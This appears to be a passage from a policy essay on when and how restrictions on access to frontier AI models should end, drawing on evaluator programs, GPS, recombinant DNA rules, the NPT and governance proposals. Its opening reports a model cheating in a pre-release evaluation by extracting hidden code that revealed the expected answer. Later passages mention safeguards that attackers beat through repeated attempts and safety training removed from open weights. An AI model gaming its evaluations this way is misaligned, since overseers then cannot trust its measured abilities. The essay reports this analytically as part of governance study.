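A model can also make its test score unreliable by cheating. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating than from any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured ability therefore depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. If a rule had allowed wider access to the model below a certain score, OpenAI and its critics could both have claimed that METR's results supported them.

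Some people will have reasons to manipulate a condition for broadening access so that it is met, and others so that it isn't. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy a condition, whatever its purpose. If the condition is a period without AI accidents, someone who wants the restriction to continue could deliberately cause an accident.

Rules based on a model's characteristics, such as a threshold for the computing power used to train it, may also soon be out of date, and regulators may struggle to update them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Aviation has a partial solution. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a standard, DO-330, that defines which changes to a software tool require a new review. The applicant has to prove that a change doesn't need one. According to the paper, no current AI governance document includes a comparable statement of when the document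 itself stops being valid.

A list of triggering events would suit access decisions well. If another developer published an equally capable open model, as Z.ai arguably did in August 2026, that could trigger a review of whether the restriction still achieved anything. The discovery of a serious new way around a model's safeguards could trigger temporary limits on access. Both events are easier to recognize than a general state of readiness.

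### Who decides, and who can object

Someone still has to interpret the evidence. A developer has a conflict of interest, and so does an official who fears blame, because nobody can point to the discoveries that a delay prevented. An outside body should therefore have to give specific reasons each time it extends a restriction, and access should open if the body misses its deadline.

In the United States, an agency that licensed AI models would probably have to publish its proposed criteria and invite comments before adopting them, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Excluded companies would then have a chance to object, which they didn't have with the White House's unpublished framework. But the process could easily take longer than the gap between two generations of models, and an agency might avoid it by citing military needs or an emergency.

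Spreading a capability among several holders can make wider access more or less likely, depending on the rule they follow. Suppose three companies have equivalent models, and each independently has a 30% chance of wanting to open its model within a year.

| Rule | Chance that access opens within a year |
|---|---|
| Any company can open alone | 66% |
| Two companies have to agree | 22% |
| All three have to agree | 3% |

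Letting companies act alone protects well against permanent restriction but makes a careless release more likely. Joint control prevents careless releases but makes it easy for one reluctant member to block wider access. Real companies influence one another and may answer to the same government, so having several probably helps less than these figures indicate.

A right of appeal helps people whom a sensible general rule wrongly excludes, such as a hospital's security team that a developer has mistaken for attackers. The team would need written reasons for the refusal, a reviewer who doesn't work for the developer, and an answer within days. If a restriction lasts four months and an appeal takes three, winning gives the team access at most one month early. The developer may have to keep some of its reasons secret to stop attackers from learning how to pass the check, in which case the reviewer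 would need to see evidence that the applicant can't. Appeals matter most for permanent restrictions, because a rejected applicant can't wait for them to end.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Sam Altman then promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set conditions for these arrangements (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

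Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI started smaller, with assessments by the four groups named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November. Apollo Research sent six people for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

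MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion but praises the choice of evaluators and hopes the pilot leads to more. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but OpenAI had noticeably scaled back a public promise in about two months and had set no date for delivering the rest.

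Evaluators' right to publish may matter as much as their access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June report, whereas Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers need to know those conditions and limits because they can't tell what an evaluator's silence means without knowing what the evaluator could see. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) likewise questions whether access alone will produce useful results.

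*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders at most labs can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. It calls for labs to name the person who can stop a system, give the date that arrangement began, publish figures on how people use it, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. A lab could publish this on its own. A contract could then give an outsider the power to stop a system, and a law could eventually make the arrangement permanent.

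These steps would mostly help outsiders prevent a dangerous release. A restrict-first strategy also needs someone who can lift a restriction the developer wants to keep, and evaluators don't have that power either.

### Recombinant DNA, GPS and nuclear weapons

Biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and some worried that they might create new diseases. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued strict rules. The rules banned six kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment.

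NIH relaxed these rules as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* bacteria used in most laboratories was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into such bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened the rules at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt.

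The NIH rules are the best precedent for a restriction that loosens in response to tests. NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding, and researchers could study the danger safely under containment. Incentives also favored loosening, because the rules mainly held back influential scientists who were eager to do the experiments, and NIH had good reason to want the research done and gained nothing from keeping the rules strict. An AI developer with exclusive use of a model does gain from a restriction, so it is less likely to look hard for evidence that the restriction is unnecessary.

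GPS is closer to today's AI services, because the US government ran the system and gave the public a weaker version. The military reduced the accuracy of civilian signals so that enemies couldn't use them to aim weapons. A civilian receiver could be off by about 100 meters. In 1996 President Clinton announced that the government intended to end this policy within ten years, and that the president would review it annually from 2000. Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, which made civilian GPS roughly ten times more accurate.

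The military had since developed a way to deny the signals in a particular region, so it no longer had to degrade them for everyone. The restriction had also lost much of its value, because the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error the military had added, and Europe was planning a rival system. The review date gave the government an occasion to lift the restriction, but it did so when it had little to lose.

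In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the civilian signal in this way. A later president could have reversed Clinton's decision, but couldn't easily add a missing feature to satellites in orbit. Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to undo. The military still kept encrypted GPS signals for itself.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what can happen when a commitment has no deadline. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five that already had them may keep them for the time being. Article VI commits all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but it sets no deadline and creates no body that can order a country to disarm. All five countries still have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads,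 but largely through separate agreements. Finke notes that one of those agreements, New START, has now expired.

The other countries once had some leverage, because the treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new commitments on disarmament, again without an enforceable deadline. Most of them valued the treaty because it kept their neighbors from getting nuclear weapons, so carrying out a threat to let it lapse would have hurt them too. People excluded from an AI system could face the same difficulty if the restriction also protects them from attack.

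The comparison has an important limit, because the nuclear powers promised to give up a weapon, not to share it. But treaties are often vague about what would end them. Finke surveyed the nuclear treaty and several others on arms and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly explain how a country can withdraw.

### Proposals for access to AI

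Companies could start by adding access rules to the safety frameworks they already publish. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) propose that a developer test each kind of access for each group of users. It might find that the public can safely use a chat window but that only vetted researchers can safely retrain the model. The developer would also commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing each kind of access.

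This would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic declared its safeguards ready without having published the standard they had to meet. A company could adopt such a policy immediately, without a new law. But the company would write the policy, judge whether it had met the conditions, and remain free to change them. Kembery and Reed acknowledge that a badly implemented policy could weaken support for legislation without improving access decisions.

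Others want an independent body to take over from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* proposes an industry organization with its own board and funding, which every leading lab would join. American nuclear utilities did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident, because a disaster at one plant would have hurt them all. Large cloud companies could make joining worthwhile by hosting only models the organization had approved. If a lab publicly accepted the rules and then broke them, the Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deception, as it already does to support self-regulation in online advertising.

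The essay admits that a badly designed body could become a cartel whose members deny licenses to their competitors. Enforcement would also be limited, because the Commission could hold a lab only to its own promises. The rules would therefore do nothing to end restrictions unless they included dates or triggers.

A more modest plan, *Proposal*, would give a standard group of organizations two to three months of early access to each new model. They would publish regular reports on whether they thought each model was safe, which would build a record of whose judgment was good. Later, a release might need approval from a large majority of them. One commenter objects that the organizations people consider trustworthy will already be powerful, and early access would give them more power. The author replies that a few months is a small advantage and that the organizations could rotate.

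The voting rule is a bigger problem than the early access, because early users who profit from exclusivity would be voting on when to end it. If there were 60 organizations and a release needed votes from two-thirds of them, 21 could block it. The early users should be able to publish warnings, but someone who doesn't benefit from delay should make the decision.

*After Mythos*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that developers alone shouldn't decide whether to release models with dangerous capabilities. Amodei largely agrees in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants mandatory outside testing for the largest models, and he wants the government to be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. This power would cover only hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. It would also need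 protections against political favoritism. These limits would prevent some abuses, but Amodei doesn't propose letting the government require a company to release a model that has passed.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would have independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign each system to one of three tiers. They would score the system on four scales, with the highest score deciding the result:

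tier = max(capability, autonomy, danger of the field it is used in, purpose and demonstrated safety)

A simple program for designing biological molecules could therefore end up in the most restricted tier because of its field, even if it scored low on everything else. This is reasonable for a dangerous tool, but the rule lets one high score outweigh all other evidence. The proposal also sets no schedule for moving a system to a less restricted tier. If the thresholds stay fixed, a frontier model could remain restricted long after equivalent systems became common. If they rise as frontier models improve, a model could move down automatically while it was still dangerous.

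### A shared project modelled on Intelsat

The most ambitious proposal is a shared international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all economically useful intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, models the project on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global system of communications satellites.

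The United States could have built such a system alone, but it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed an interim agreement with a small group of allies. The agreement gave it 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. In return, it had to convene talks on a permanent agreement, which began in 1969. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, and transferred management from an American company to Intelsat itself.

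This is a rare case of a leader giving up control on roughly the terms it had accepted at the start. The United States tried to prolong the interim period. But all sides expected its technical lead to shrink, it needed other countries to build or permit ground stations, and it cared most about the early decisions. MacAskill and Hadshar recognize that the United States might refuse a similar deal for AI if it expected its dominance to grow.

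MacAskill drafted a treaty for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and eight other founding countries would share 15%. All founders would have access to shutdown switches for the project's data centers. If the technology allowed it, each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Permanent arrangements would replace the treaty within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

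These physical checks are the proposal's best feature, because they don't depend on the leading country keeping its word. The end date is weaker, because five years after AGI could be far too late if AI makes technology advance as fast as MacAskill himself expects.

The voting rules could also keep access narrow. Releasing a model's weights would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto it. The United States might even gain control of major decisions, because companies could buy up to 23% of the equity as non-voting shares. If they bought all 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have at least 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. MacAskill adds in his summary that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, but the voting clause in his draft treaty omits this requirement.

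Members of the project would have to stop training frontier models outside it, which would remove the rivals that have done most to widen access so far. MacAskill accepts that centralization could lead to abuse of power and that leaving most of the world out of the founding group is unjust, but he thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to give several countries a say. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* has the opposite worry, and doubts that so many partners could keep the technology from spreading. The proposal is more attractive if it replaces control by one government than if it replaces several competing companies.

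### Opening early and limiting specific uses

A gradualist approach to AI would give everyone a guarded version of each model from the start. The developer would block only specific dangerous uses while governments built public oversight. GPS has worked roughly this way since 2000, with accurate signals for everyone and the option to deny them in a particular place.

Under this approach, a developer would publish a list of blocked uses, with a reason and a review date for each. A security researcher might learn, for example, that the model won't write attack programs until a review in March, and could apply for an earlier exception. Outside evaluators would examine the full version, including how the developer's own staff used it. People making urgent repairs would still get early access, but most people could use the model for other work without waiting for those repairs.

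Early use also produces evidence that a closed group might miss, as the public challenge in Zou and colleagues' trial did. People who already rely on a model have a reason to protest if the developer takes it away. An oversight body would gain practice settling minor disputes about blocked uses, which would ease what Brett calls the start-up problem.

The most obvious weakness is that safeguards fail. Suppose they stop 99% of attempts at a dangerous request. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after ten attempts lowers the chance to about 10%, but a determined attacker can open more accounts. The approach therefore depends on monitoring users, which reduces their privacy, and on being able to block them.

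It also works poorly for open weights. MAIAM cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. A gradualist could publish the weights of weaker models early, but would need much stronger evidence before publishing the weights of a model whose safety depends on its safeguards.

A developer can block only the dangers it knows about. Another dangerous ability could emerge unplanned, as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill did, and go unnoticed. A private testing period is therefore necessary even under gradualism, especially where one mistake could kill a great many people.

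Specific limits can also become permanent. The commenter on *Proposal* thinks the restrictions on the public Fable models are meant to last. A developer could offer everyone a guarded chat window indefinitely and call this openness, much as some Arab governments used small reforms to avoid larger ones. Review dates would help only if an outsider could remove a restriction that the developer failed to justify.

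Oversight may also lag behind access, because a company can admit a million users in a day and a legislature may need years to create a regulator. Once most people have a useful model, they may lose interest in who controls it, just as good government seems to have weakened the pressure for reform in Singapore. Making public access wait for the regulator would bring back the original problem. It would be better to limit the developer's own head start, for example by letting its staff use a new model for only a few weeks unless outside evaluators have begun work. Delaying oversight would then shorten the developer's head start, and the public wouldn't have to wait for oversight to get access.
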